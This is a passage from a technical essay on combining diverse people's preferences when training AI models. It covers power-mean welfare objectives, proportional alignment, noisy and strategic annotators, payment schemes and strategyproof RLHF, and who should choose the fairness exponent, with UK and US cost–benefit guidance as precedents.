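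The comparisons do limit how large each group can be. Everyone whose favourite is response i prefers it to every alternative, so the group's share can't exceed i's lowest win rate against any of them. Kim and colleagues call this upper bound u_i and give each response a probability of

u_i / (u_1 + … + u_M),

where M is the number of responses. In the example, the bounds are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, so the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. In either population, every group's favourite then gets at least three quarters of the probability that the group's share warrants.

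Kim and colleagues prove that this rule satisfies four axioms:

1. Monotonicity: moving a response up in someone's ranking never makes the policy less likely to give it.
2. Pareto efficiency: if everyone prefers one response to another, the policy gives the preferred one at least as often.
3. Population-proportional alignment: the probability of each group's favourite is at least a fraction α of the group's share. The fraction must be above zero but can depend on the population.
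4. Population-bounded manipulability: a group that misreports its preferences can't raise its favourite's probability above a limit that depends on the group's share.

Pooled RLHF and Nash learning from human feedback violate the last two. Picking a random person's favourite satisfies all four, but a developer can't do this with anonymous comparisons because they don't reveal the shares.

With only two responses, the bounds equal the true shares, so the rule selects A 90% of the time in the earlier example. With more responses, the guarantee can be weak. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on anonymous comparisons can guarantee an α above 2/M for every population. With ten responses, that limit is 20%. If some people make more comparisons than others, the inferred shares reflect each group's share of the comparisons rather than its share of the population.

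The first test used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and 100,000 sampled comparisons. The new method reached an average α of 0.49, while pooled RLHF and Nash learning from human feedback both scored 0. But people preferred the new method's choice to a random film only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for pooled RLHF and 77% for Nash learning. The upper bounds on the 20 groups' shares averaged 19%, although the shares themselves must average 5%, so the comparisons left considerable uncertainty about group sizes.

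The evidence for language models is weaker. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to name a favourite colour from ten options, using comparisons from 1,000 simulated people. Their method reached an α of 0.09, compared with 0 for DPO. Both scores are worse than that of naming a colour uniformly at random, which is at least 0.1 because no group's share can exceed 1.

Another test used GPT-4.1 to simulate two groups with shares of 80% and 20%. When the groups disagreed about whether answers should be friendly, the new method raised α from 0.38 under DPO to 0.50. When they disagreed about how expert the answers should be, it raised α only from 0.13 to 0.14, which means one group's preferred kind of answer appeared about a seventh as often as its share warranted. Kim and colleagues call their experiments initial evidence.

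Recording which comparisons come from the same person helps more than collecting more anonymous ones. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of preference types in a population. In the example with three responses, a developer could ask each person to compare response 3 with response 1, and then 1 with 2. The answers would distinguish the two populations, because people who prefer 3 to 1 also prefer 1 to 2 in the first population but prefer 2 to 1 in the second.

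### People missing from the data

The preference data come from a small number of evaluators, and Halpern and colleagues point out that the reward model must generalize from them to a broader population. Anyone whose preferences are missing from the data effectively has a weight of zero. Cousins requires every weight to be positive so that the objective ignores no part of the population. However, a developer can't assign a weight to a group it hasn't listed as a stakeholder.

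Lowering p doesn't correct for a missing stakeholder either. If C is left out of the earlier example, policies X, Y and Z give the remaining stakeholders rewards of (9, 9), (6, 6) and (4, 4). Every power mean, including the worst-off objective, then selects X, although X gives C only 1.

If a group is underrepresented rather than absent, the developer can raise its weight. Suppose a group makes up 10% of users but only ten of 1,000 annotators. Giving the group 10% of the weight makes each of those ten people count 11 times as much as any other annotator. This also amplifies their random errors, and the correction works only if they resemble the rest of their group, which people who take paid annotation work may not.

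The developer also has to decide which population the annotators should represent. A model can affect people who never use it, such as job applicants whose applications it screens. If the annotators represent only current users, the objective leaves those people out, however well the users are sampled.

### Equal standing or protection for small communities

The main argument for equal group weights is that they protect small communities. If a language community makes up 1% of the population, the Nash objective with population weights guarantees it only 1% of the highest reward it could get from a model trained for it alone. With equal weights for ten groups, the guarantee rises to 10%. The increase matters most to a community that would be outnumbered on every question it cares about.

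The argument for equal weight per person is that everyone has the same standing, whatever group they belong to. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018) includes this idea in its symmetry axiom, under which welfare depends on the rewards but not on who receives which. Equal group weights violate this axiom when groups differ in size. Suppose one group has 90 people and another has ten, and a policy gives ten people a reward of 1 and everyone else nothing. If the groups have equal weight, the weighted average reward is 0.5 when those ten people are the whole small group, but about 0.06 when they all belong to the large one. With equal weight per person, it is 0.1 in both cases.

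Equal group weights also help small groups that are already well off. Population weights with a lower p direct help to whoever has the lowest reward, so this combination seems the better default when the concern is disadvantage rather than a community's survival as a community. Using equal group weights also requires justifying why these groups, and not their subgroups, should count equally.

A developer who can't decide on weights could specify a range of acceptable ones and maximize the lowest welfare that any weights in the range produce. Cousins (2024), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, describes this as a game in which one player designs a world and an opponent then picks the least favourable weights. The designer maximizes the weighted average if only one set of weights is permitted, and the welfare of the worst-off stakeholder if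 there is no restriction, as with uncertainty about the mix of users.

Such a range does not necessarily lead to a result halfway between the results at its ends. If B's supporters could have any weight from 10% to 50%, applying the same approach to the Nash objective makes the model answer A half the time, exactly as it would if the developer had given the groups equal weight.

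## Stakeholders who are hard to satisfy, noisy or strategic

A low reward counts for more as p falls, whatever the reason for it. A stakeholder's reward may be low because the model serves them poorly, but also because nothing would satisfy them, their data contain errors, or they are pretending to be worse off than they are.

### When nothing satisfies a stakeholder

Suppose policy S gives A, B and C rewards of (9, 9, 1.0), and policy T gives them (2, 2, 1.1). Switching from S to T makes A and B lose seven units each, while C gains 0.1. The worst-off objective selects T, and the average and Nash objectives select S. S has the higher power mean until p falls to about −3. If C gained only 0.01, that threshold would be about −5.3.

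C may not be badly treated under S. If no policy can give C more than 1.1, S already gives C 91% of what is possible. One fix is to measure each stakeholder's shortfall from their own best attainable value. If A and B can get at most 9, the shortfalls are (0, 0, 0.1) under S and (7, 7, 0) under T, so minimizing the largest shortfall selects S. Shortfalls are losses, so a developer would combine them as malfare. When malfare is the plain average, the fix doesn't change how policies rank, because it shifts every policy's average by the same amount. Like gains over the reference policy, shortfalls don't depend on the unknown zero point.

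*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) applies this idea to prediction. A group's regret is the model's loss on that group minus the lowest loss any available model achieves there. In the paper's example, one group has clean labels, another has noisy labels, and there are two models to choose from. Minimizing the largest loss selects a model with a worst-group regret of 0.21, while the other model's is 0.03. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) describes the regret method as subtracting each group's intrinsic difficulty, which makes the remaining losses easier to compare.

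The developer first has to find each stakeholder's best attainable value. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2024) does this by fitting a separate model to each group. For a language model, that could mean an extra training run per stakeholder. A separate model can also fit a very small group's examples almost perfectly, which overstates the group's best attainable value and therefore its shortfall.

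The answer also depends on what counts as attainable. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) subtracts the Bayes risk, which is the lowest loss any predictor could reach, including predictors outside the class the developer is training. Suppose C uses a screen reader, and the current model can't format its answers to suit one. C's shortfall under S is 0.1 compared with the best this model can do, but 8 compared with a better model that would give C a reward of 9. Measuring shortfall only against the current model's best gives developers no reason to fix that model's limitations.

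The main objection to shortfalls is that a low attainable reward may itself be a reason for priority. If C is seriously ill and even the best advice helps only a little, many egalitarians would say that C has a stronger claim to that help. This reasoning doesn't apply if C simply rates everything harshly. C's fitted rewards are low in both cases, so someone has to judge why. Agarwal and Zhang themselves describe a case in which minimizing the largest loss, rather than the largest regret, is "arguably the right choice".

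Comparing shortfalls can also favour people who have more to lose. In the earlier example of X (9, 9, 1), Y (6, 6, 3) and Z (4, 4, 4), the best attainable values are 9, 9 and 4. The shortfalls are (0, 0, 3) under X, (3, 3, 1) under Y and (5, 5, 0) under Z. X has the lowest malfare at every finite exponent and ties with Y in the worst-case limit, although C could have had four times as much. Measuring each reward as a fraction of the stakeholder's best value gives a more balanced result. The lowest fraction is 25% under X, 67% under Y and 44% under Z, so the worst-off objective selects Y, and it still ranks S above T. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest a related floor for use with the average, under which, compared with a model that chooses at random, nobody may lose more than a set fraction of the most they could have gained.

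### When the lowest estimate is a mistake

Developers see only estimates of stakeholders' rewards. Suppose M groups have the same true reward, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The average of the estimates is correct on average, but the lowest estimate is too low by roughly

σ · √(2 ln M).

To see why, let Z be the largest amount by which any estimate falls below the truth. For any t above 0, exp(t · E[Z]) is at most E[exp(tZ)], which is at most the sum of M terms that each equal exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

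E[Z] ≤ (ln M)/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln M)/σ, where it equals σ · √(2 ln M). This is an upper bound, and the true bias approaches it slowly as the number of groups grows. With ten groups, the bias is 1.5σ and the bound is 2.1σ. With 1,000 groups, the bias is 3.2σ and the bound is 3.7σ.

The bias is much smaller at moderate values of p. If 100 stakeholders all have a true reward of 5 and σ is 0.5, the estimated power mean is too low by about 0.03 at p = 0, 0.05 at p = −1 and 0.16 at p = −5. Under the worst-off objective, it is too low by 1.25.

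The greater danger is that training concentrates on whichever group has the lowest estimate, which is often a small group with a large error. A bias that affected every policy equally would matter less because it wouldn't change their ranking. Suppose ten groups have the same true reward, nine of the estimates have a standard error of 0.1, and the tenth, from a small group, has a standard error of 1. The small group has the lowest estimate about 44% of the time, and in those cases its estimate is about 0.9 too low on average. Training then puts extra weight on a group that is no worse off than the others. A developer can avoid the biased estimate by using half the data to find the lowest group and the other half to measure its reward, but the choice of group will still depend partly on luck.

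Careless answers also distort a group's influence, because they shrink the gaps between its fitted rewards. If each group's reward is set to zero under the reference policy and noise halves one group's gaps, that group has half its proper influence at p = 1, the right amount at p = 0 and twice the right amount at p = −1.

### Worst-group training on mislabelled data

*Focus on the Common Good* (Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi, 2021) tested how errors in one group's labels affect Group-DRO, which trains on whichever group currently has the highest loss. The data came from three groups that followed the same simple rule, two with 450 examples each and one with 100. The researchers flipped 20% of the training labels in one of the large groups.

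Group-DRO trained only on the group with flipped labels. Even a model that uses the true rule and the correct error rate of 20% has an average log-loss of 0.50 on that group (−0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2). The other groups' losses can fall well below this, so they never get any weight. The best model for the noisy group assigns its answers only 80% probability. This gives the clean groups a loss of 0.22 for no benefit to them, because their labels are certain.

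A more moderate exponent reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the noisy group's loss is 0.5 and the other two groups' losses are 0.1, the noisy group has a third of the weight under the average, 71% when the malfare exponent is 2, and 93% when it is 3. Minimizing the largest shortfall also helps, because it subtracts the noisy group's unavoidable loss of 0.50. The best model is then 92% confident, and every group is within 0.08 of its own lowest loss.

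Piratla and colleagues propose a different remedy, Common Gradient Descent (CGD). At each step, it gives more weight to the groups where training would most reduce the average loss across all groups. Over six runs, the worst group's test loss averaged 0.25 with CGD and 0.35 with Group-DRO. In another test, three groups of 499, 499 and 2 examples each followed a slightly different rule. Group-DRO gave half the weight to the group with two examples, and its worst group's loss was 0.77, compared with 0.59 for CGD.

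However, CGD minimizes the equally weighted average of the groups' losses, so it no longer aims to help the worst-off group. This does no harm when all the groups follow the same rule, and little when one group's rule lies midway between the others'. When groups want incompatible things, CGD can neglect one of them just as an average does. A common correction for small groups adds C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, where C is a constant, because models tend to overfit small groups, which makes their training losses misleadingly low. If a small group's loss is high only because of labelling errors, the correction directs even more training to it.

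The problem is worse when the objective can single out individual examples. In *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios* (2022), methods that could freely reweight every example quickly fell to 50% accuracy in every group, no better than guessing, as random label errors increased. The paper attributes this to the methods putting far too much weight on the mislabelled examples. A version whose weights had to come from a parametric model lost accuracy much more slowly.

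*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) reports a similar result on two image datasets with random label errors. A method that gives extra weight to examples an earlier model got wrong mostly selected the mislabelled ones. Restricting the weights to depend on a few simple features prevented this, because no simple feature separates wrong labels from correct ones. The method in *Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization* (2023), which learns groups instead of taking them as given, also had higher worst-group accuracy than Group-DRO when some labels in a language dataset were wrong.

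These experiments concern prediction errors, so they are only indirect evidence about preferences. They suggest that treating every annotator as a separate stakeholder is risky under the worst-off objective, since a single careless person could receive all the weight. Averaging over large groups removes much of the effect of carelessness, but it can hide a member who is badly off.

Developers can also try to identify careless annotators directly. *Users as Annotators* (2025) gives users responses from two models, one known to perform better, and uses their choices to estimate how well they annotate. This works if everyone would, on reflection, prefer the better model's responses. If a minority sincerely prefers the other model's style, the method gives less weight to that minority, which a low p was meant to protect. Negative tilting, which gives less weight to groups with high losses, carries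 the same risk.

### The most useful lie depends on p

Some stakeholders misreport their preferences on purpose. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that annotators become strategic once they understand how a developer combines their answers. A procedure is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

Rescaling someone's rewards changes their effective weight, so people gain influence by exaggerating their rewards when p is above 0 and by understating them when p is below 0. In the example of X, Y and Z, C can get Z under the average objective by reporting rewards at five times their true size. Under the worst-off objective, A can get X by reporting a tenth of the true rewards. The lowest reported reward is then 0.9 under X, 0.6 under Y and 0.4 under Z. At p = 0, rescaling doesn't affect the choice, but C can still get Z by subtracting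 2.3 from every reward, after which X counts as worth nothing to C.

People who only compare responses can't report inflated numbers, but they can change how consistently they answer. Someone could make a reward gap of 3 look like 0.3 by picking their preferred response 57% of the time instead of 95%. Under the worst-off objective, answering partly at random can therefore be a deliberate strategy, which a developer would find hard to distinguish from carelessness.

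Park and colleagues give an example in which labelers report probabilities. All labelers but one believe that the first of two answers deserves 20% and the second 80%, written (0.2, 0.8). The dissenter's opinion is (0.6, 0.4). The developer takes the lowest probability that anyone reports for each answer and rescales the results to sum to 1. If everyone is honest, the lowest probabilities are 0.2 and 0.4, which rescale to (1/3, 2/3). If the dissenter instead reports (13/15, 2/15), the lowest probabilities are 0.2 and 2/15, which rescale to the dissenter's true opinion, (0.6, 0.4), however many labelers disagree.

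The minimum is one of a family of rules that take a power mean of the reported probabilities for each answer and then rescale. The table shows the combined probability of the first answer under four of these rules when there are ten labelers. Nine honestly report (0.2, 0.8), and the tenth, the dissenter, gives one of three possible reports.

| p | Honest (0.6, 0.4) | (13/15, 2/15) | (0.99, 0.01) |
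|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 27% | 28% |
| 0 | 23% | 26% | 31% |
| −1 | 23% | 29% | 71% |
| −∞ | 33% | 60% | 95% |

At p = 1, even a dissenter who claims certainty can't raise the result above 28%. At p = 0, the dissenter can raise it to 60%, but only by giving the second answer a probability of about one in 15 million, so a limit on extreme reports would prevent this. At p = −1 and below, one person in ten can still reverse the outcome even if no report can be more extreme than 99%.

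### Paying for honesty

Economists' standard remedy for misreporting is to charge people for the effect of their reports on others. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) study groups that submit reward models to a developer who trains a language model to maximize total welfare. They prove that, without such charges, honesty is not a group's best strategy under a condition that they consider highly likely to hold. For example, a group can gain by understating how much it likes one response so that the model more often gives another that it prefers.

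Park and colleagues' scheme adapts the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a method from auction theory. It has two parts:

1. Choose the combined opinion with the smallest total distance from all the reported opinions.
2. Charge each labeler the total distance between that result and the other labelers' reports, minus the smallest total distance that those reports would have allowed without this labeler.

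A labeler wants to minimize the distance between the result and their own true opinion, plus the charge. This sum equals the total distance from everyone's opinions, apart from a term the labeler can't influence. Since the rule minimizes that total, the labeler does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report.

Suppose distance is the squared difference in the first answer's probability, so that the combined opinion is the average. If nine labelers honestly report 0.2 and a dissenter honestly reports 0.6, the average is 0.24. The dissenter's distance from it is 0.36² = 0.1296 and the charge is 9 × 0.04² = 0.0144, for a total of 0.144. If the dissenter instead claims 1.0, the average moves to 0.28. The distance falls to 0.1024, but the charge rises to 0.0576, so the total rises to 0.16 and lying leaves the dissenter worse off.

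Park and colleagues prove that each finite p in their family has a matching measure of distance for which that rule minimizes the total distance, so a suitable payment exists for each one. But the payment guarantees honesty only if labelers dislike outcomes according to that measure, and by an amount they would trade for money. A developer who chooses p = −1 because it seems fair has no reason to think that labelers' dissatisfaction has that form.

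Charging annotators also raises practical problems. Most expect to be paid for their work, and a fixed charge deters a poor annotator more than a wealthy advocacy group. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose the charges through taxes, or that companies could adjust what they pay annotators. Their experiments on text summaries did not test the charges.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* also points to older methods, such as Bayesian truth serum and output agreement, that pay people according to how their answers relate to other people's. These methods can reward careful answers when nobody knows the correct one, but they are less suited to people who care more about the trained model than about the fee. Paying people only for agreeing with each other would also encourage a minority to report the majority's view.

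### What strategyproofness costs

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study methods without payments in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They show that labelers can manipulate MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the lowest group reward. They also show that labelers can manipulate the cautious algorithm of Zhong and colleagues when it maximizes average welfare.

In their MaxMin-RLHF example, responses have two features. Response a has features (1/2, 1/2), and response b has (3/4, 0). The first labeler's reward is the first feature alone, and the second labeler's is the average of the two. Response a is worth 1/2 to both. Response b is worth 3/4 to the first labeler and 3/8 to the second, so an honest comparison selects a. But if the first labeler claims to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, a appears to be worth 0 to them, and the method switches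 to b. (If the policy could mix responses, it would give b about 57% of the time, and the first labeler would still gain.)

Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one labeler destroys almost all the average welfare by misreporting their preferences. One response serves everyone else well. Another gives this labeler a tiny benefit and the others nothing, but it also has a feature that nobody cares about. The labeler claims to care intensely about that feature, so the algorithm selects that response.

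They then prove that guaranteeing honesty can greatly reduce welfare. With k labelers, any strategyproof method attains at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare in the worst case, even with unlimited data. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. By this theorem, a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one particular voter or never choose among more than two fixed options. In the version for rules that use chance, a strategyproof rule must be a random mixture of these two kinds.

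Suppose each of ten labelers has a different favourite response, worth 1 to that labeler and almost nothing to the others. They all have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. Choosing that response gives an average reward of 0.99, while following any one labeler gives about 0.1. Following the same labeler every time is even worse under the Nash and worst-off objectives, because the other nine get almost nothing. Following a labeler drawn at random gives each an expected reward of about 0.1.

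Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by restricting the problem. They assume that each reward is a weighted sum of known features, and their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has three steps:

1. Estimate each labeler's feature weights from their comparisons, with a confidence set around each estimate.
2. Take the median of the labelers' weights for each feature separately, for every combination of plausible weights.
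3. Choose the policy whose lowest plausible value, according to these medians, is highest.

A median gives people little reason to exaggerate. If three labelers assign brevity weights of −1, 0.5 and 2, the median is 0.5, and it remains 0.5 even if the third labeler reports 200 instead of 2. A labeler can change the median only by reporting a weight on the other side of it, which moves the result away from what they want.

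This reasoning requires that the policy can set each feature independently of the others. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore assume that the attainable combinations of features form a box. The assumption is a strong one for language models, since a response can't be both as brief and as detailed as possible. Even with it, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because estimation errors can flip the sign of a median close to zero. With d features and n comparisons per labeler, labeler i can gain at most about

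κ_i · √(d/n)

by misreporting, ignoring logarithmic factors. The factor κ_i is larger when labeler i's comparisons reveal less about the policies that training could produce. It depends on all possible policies, not only the best one, because a lie could lead to any of them.

If everyone is honest, the shortfall in average welfare is at most of order

√(d/k) + κ* · k · √(d/n),

where κ* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy. To keep the second term from growing, a developer who recruits ten times as many labelers needs 100 times as many comparisons from each of them.

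The first term is also too optimistic for some populations. Kleine Buening and colleagues' proof relies on the median approaching the average as the number of labelers grows, which doesn't happen when preferences are lopsided. If 90% of people give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 10% give it a weight of 2, the average weight is 0.11 but the median stays at −0.1. The method then minimizes a feature it should maximize, however many people take part. It stops people from exaggerating by ignoring how strongly they feel, so it also ignores a minority's sincere strong feelings.

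### Voting on each question

In 2026, Wojtowicz and colleagues described other strategyproof methods for a model that chooses between pairs of responses. One method holds a separate vote on each question and records only which response each person prefers, so nobody can gain influence by exaggerating. Any voting rule works if an extra vote for a response never makes it less likely to be chosen and a unanimous vote always decides the outcome. One such rule picks a person at random, with probabilities fixed in advance, and follows their preference. A single trained model can at least approximately reproduce each person's expected welfare under this lottery, so developers don't have to run it for every question.

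The random choice can lose almost all the attainable average welfare, or even do harm, when a few people care strongly about something that a large majority weakly opposes. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that it lost only a limited part of the best average welfare on real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses. The participants in these datasets had no reason to lie, so the test measures how much welfare the method loses when people are honest, not how much manipulation it would prevent.

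Pooled RLHF belongs to the same family and is strategyproof in this framework if people always choose the response they prefer and the mix of questions is the same in training and in use. The result applies to a model that chooses each response with the probability given by the fitted Bradley–Terry model. It doesn't cover a policy trained to find the highest-scoring of many responses, where Borda count is known to reward misreporting.

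In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim and colleagues settle for a limit on manipulation instead of full strategyproofness. A group never gains by hiding its favourite response, but it can sometimes gain by misreporting how it ranks the others, for example by placing a strong rival to that favourite last.

Strategyproof methods that follow one person at a time also miss compromises. In the 70/30 example, a randomly drawn person would never choose the response worth 0.6 to everyone.

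## Who sets the parameter

Stakeholders who can't gain by misreporting their rewards may still gain by getting p changed. In the earlier example, policy Z wins if p is below about −3.1, which is best for C, and policy X wins if p is above 0.21, which is best for A and B. The developer, a public body or the affected people could choose p, or someone could infer it from past decisions.

### The developer

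The developer sets p by default, because it writes the training objective, and there are practical reasons to leave it that way. The developer can train policies at several values of p and compare what each stakeholder gets. It also knows how reliable each reward model is, so it can avoid a very negative p when the worst-off group's reward model was trained on only 100 comparisons. If the model treats someone badly, the developer is clearly responsible.

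The main objection to letting the developer set p is that the developer has interests of its own. If A and B pay for the model and C uses a free version, a company that depends on subscriptions has a reason to prefer policy X, and it can present p = 1 as a technical default. C can't tell from outside whether the choice of p is responsible for its low reward, because a small weight or a poor reward model could equally be the cause.

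Developers can also narrow the choice of p without meaning to, through the data they collect. In fair-PAC learning, the same examples work for every exponent because the developer observes each group's losses. But Halpern and colleagues report that if each annotator makes only one comparison, the data can't show which of two responses a more egalitarian objective should prefer. For example, an even split between two responses could mean that everyone is indifferent, so either response is harmless, or that half the people strongly prefer each one, so either response leaves half of them badly off.

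Asking each person for two comparisons, or for the best of three responses, can resolve this under some conditions. The time people take to answer also carries information about how strongly they feel. A team that collects only one choice per person to save money may therefore have ruled out a low p before anyone discusses it.

Disclosing the parameter would at least let outsiders object to it. A natural place to do so is the model specification, the document in which a developer describes how its models should behave. A ranking of whose instructions take priority would not count as an aggregation rule, because it determines what the model does when a company's instructions conflict with a user's, but not how much one user's loss counts against another's gain.

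Stating p alone wouldn't be enough either, since adding 10 to every reward makes p = 0 favour the worst-off much less. A useful statement would also list the stakeholders, their weights, the zero point and unit of their rewards, and whether the developer takes expectations before or after applying the power mean. It would give each stakeholder's reward under the chosen p and under the plain average, so C could see what difference the choice made.

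### A public body

Governments already set a similar parameter when they assess public spending. The UK's guidance on appraisal, *The Green Book* (HM Treasury, 2026), allows analysts to count an extra £1,000 for more when it goes to a poorer household. They multiply a group's gain or loss by

(national median income / group's median income)^1.3,

after adjusting incomes for the size and make-up of households. For a group with half the national median income, the weight is about 2.5, so £1,000 counts as roughly £2,500. The exponent is an estimate, based on a review of international evidence, of how quickly the value of extra income falls as income rises. Economists call this the elasticity of the marginal utility of income.

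These are the marginal weights of a power mean of incomes. At exponent p, they are proportional to income^(p−1), so an elasticity of 1.3 corresponds to p = 1 − 1.3 = −0.3. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting future costs and benefits uses a corresponding elasticity of 1.0 for consumption and cites estimates of up to 1.5. The table shows how much the choice of elasticity matters.

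| Elasticity | p for incomes | Weight at half the median income | Weight at twice the median income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 1.3 | −0.3 | 2.46 | 0.41 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.83 | 0.35 |

If an AI developer's rewards already measure how much people benefit, the equivalent of the official weights is p = 1, not p = −0.3. The weights only correct for the fact that extra money benefits people less as they get richer. Analysts then add up the benefits without giving further priority to the worse-off.

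The Green Book is a better precedent for procedure. HM Treasury publishes the exponent and the reason for it, and analysts must show unweighted estimates beside the weighted ones, so a minister can see whether the weights changed the ranking of the options. A regulator could ask AI developers for the same disclosures without choosing p for them.

The American experience is less encouraging. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues Circular A-4, which tells federal agencies how to analyse the effects of regulations. OMB revised it in November 2023 after public comment, external peer review and review by other agencies, according to its *Issuance of Revised OMB Circular No. A-4* (2023). The revision gave agencies new options, including weights based on the marginal utility of income, as Fraas, Graham and colleagues explain in *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation*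 (2025).

According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new version applied to proposed rules starting in March 2024 and to the remaining final rules starting in January 2025. The Trump administration rescinded it in early 2025 and brought back the 2003 version. Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough* dates this to January, while *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* dates it to February. The weights were therefore available for only weeks for those final rules.

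*Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* accepts that some adjustment for distribution is desirable, but argues that OMB's distributional weights may reflect the welfare function of the Biden administration's OMB rather than society's. The same objection would apply to any p that a regulator chose for AI training. Changing p later would also take more work than changing the weights, because an analyst can recalculate a cost–benefit table, while a developer may have to retrain a model.

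Still, a public rule, unlike a single developer's policy, can make every company give the same priority to badly served users, so none of them loses customers to a competitor by doing so. But one exponent would have to cover both medical advice and film recommendations. Regulators would also have no common unit to apply it to, whereas cost–benefit analysts can at least start from pounds or dollars.

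### Inferring p from past decisions

A developer could try to infer p from the past decisions of a policymaker with a good record. Pardeshi and colleagues give the example of US health officials during the Covid-19 pandemic. Closing schools helped medically vulnerable people and probably hurt students and parents, so thousands of such decisions might show how officials balanced one group against another. The method requires data on how each decision affected each person. It estimates p from either the welfare scores the policymaker gives to decisions or choices between pairs of decisions.

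A score reveals a lot about p, because the power mean of unequal rewards rises with p. If a policymaker who weights everyone equally gives policy X, with rewards (9, 9, 1), a score of 4.33, then p must be 0. When the weights are known, the number of scores needed doesn't depend on the number of people. A choice between two policies only bounds p. Someone who prefers Y to X must have p below about 0.21, and someone who prefers Y to Z must have p above about −3.1.

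Pardeshi and colleagues prove that, with d people and known weights, the number of choices needed grows only as log d, because most patterns of choices don't fit any p. As p varies, the preference between two given reward vectors can flip fewer than 2d times. The flips for n pairs therefore divide the range of p into at most 2dn intervals, and all n choices stay the same within each interval. This means power means can produce at most 2dn of the 2^n possible patterns of choices. Once 2^n exceeds 2dn, they can't fit every pattern, so a good fit starts to be evidence about p. That happens at nine pairs for 18 people and at 26 pairs for a million.

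If the weights are unknown, the method has to learn d − 1 more numbers, and the requirement grows as d log d, whether it learns from choices or scores.

These rates describe how the requirement grows, not its size. Suppose there are 18 people and we want 95% confidence that the error rate is within ten percentage points of the lowest any power mean can achieve. Read literally, the bound for choices requires about four million choices if the weights are known and about 300 million if they are not. Most real problems should need far fewer, but no policymaker has a record of choices long enough for the guarantee to apply.

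Mistakes in the record raise the requirement further. If each recorded choice is wrong with probability ρ, the number needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is 1.6 at 10%, 6 at 30% and 100 at 45%. Pardeshi and colleagues also study a more realistic kind of noise, in which policymakers make more mistakes when two decisions are almost equally good. The probability of choosing a decision with power mean M over one with power mean M′ is

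M^τ / (M^τ + M′^τ),

where τ measures how consistent the policymaker is. At p = 0 and τ = 10, a policymaker would choose Y over X only 72% of the time.

### The food-allocation test

Pardeshi and colleagues tested their algorithm on data from a US non-profit that sends donated food to hundreds of recipient organizations. An earlier participatory project, WeBuildAI, had fitted a reward function to each of 18 stakeholders, including donors, volunteers, recipient organizations and staff. The functions used eight features, such as travel time, the poverty rate near the recipient and the time since its last donation.

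The test used simulated decisions. The researchers picked p and random weights for the 18 stakeholders, and used them to generate noisy scores or choices. The algorithm tried a grid of values of p, fitted the weights at each one by gradient descent, and kept the best-fitting combination.

With more data and less noise, the fitted weights came closer to the true ones. The fitted p also approached the true value when the data were scores and the true p was 2.72, but it varied more when the data were choices and the true p was −1.62. Pardeshi and colleagues suggest that changing p affects the fit less when p is negative, and a further run with choices at p = 1.62 gave steadier estimates. If they are right, the method estimates p least precisely when p is negative, which is also where the objective most protects the worst-off.

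The test shows that the algorithm can recover a power mean that really is there. It gives no evidence that the non-profit, or any other policymaker, decides as if maximizing one. (A policymaker with p = 2.72 would even violate the transfer principle.)

### Why a learned p does not justify itself

A policymaker might, for example, insist that everyone gets at least 3 and otherwise maximize the average. That policymaker prefers (3, 3, 3) to (9, 9, 2.9), and (9, 9, 3) to (4, 4, 4). With equal weights, a power mean fits the first choice only if p is below about −32, and the second only if p is above about −3.7. No power mean fits both, but the algorithm would still return whichever p made the fewest errors. The model is wrong for any policymaker who wants such a floor because it allows only power means. Pardeshi and colleagues acknowledge the ethical risk of imitating a policymaker with the wrong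 model, but argue that this restriction reduces it.

The learned p also depends on where the reward scale's zero is set. Choosing Y over X implies a p below 0.21 on the original scale, but below about −1.9 if the analyst adds 10 to everyone's rewards. The food-allocation rewards came from pairwise comparisons, which do not determine the zero point.

Even an accurate estimate would only describe what the policymaker did. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) points out that any prediction policy advances some social preferences, so one can ask which welfare function it maximizes. This applies to careless and prejudiced policies too. If officials neglected a region because it had no lobby, the algorithm could fit a low weight to its residents, and a system trained on the result would neglect them again. Before using a learned p, a developer needs some other reason to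 think the past decisions were fair.

Inferring p from past decisions is more useful for criticism. If an agency claims to put the worst-off first but its decisions fit p = 0.9, it should explain the discrepancy.

### Finding p by asking questions

A person without a long record can answer questions designed to elicit the exponent. *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation* (Becquey, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) does this with a version of binary search. The paper uses malfare, so the exponent applies to losses and is at least 1.

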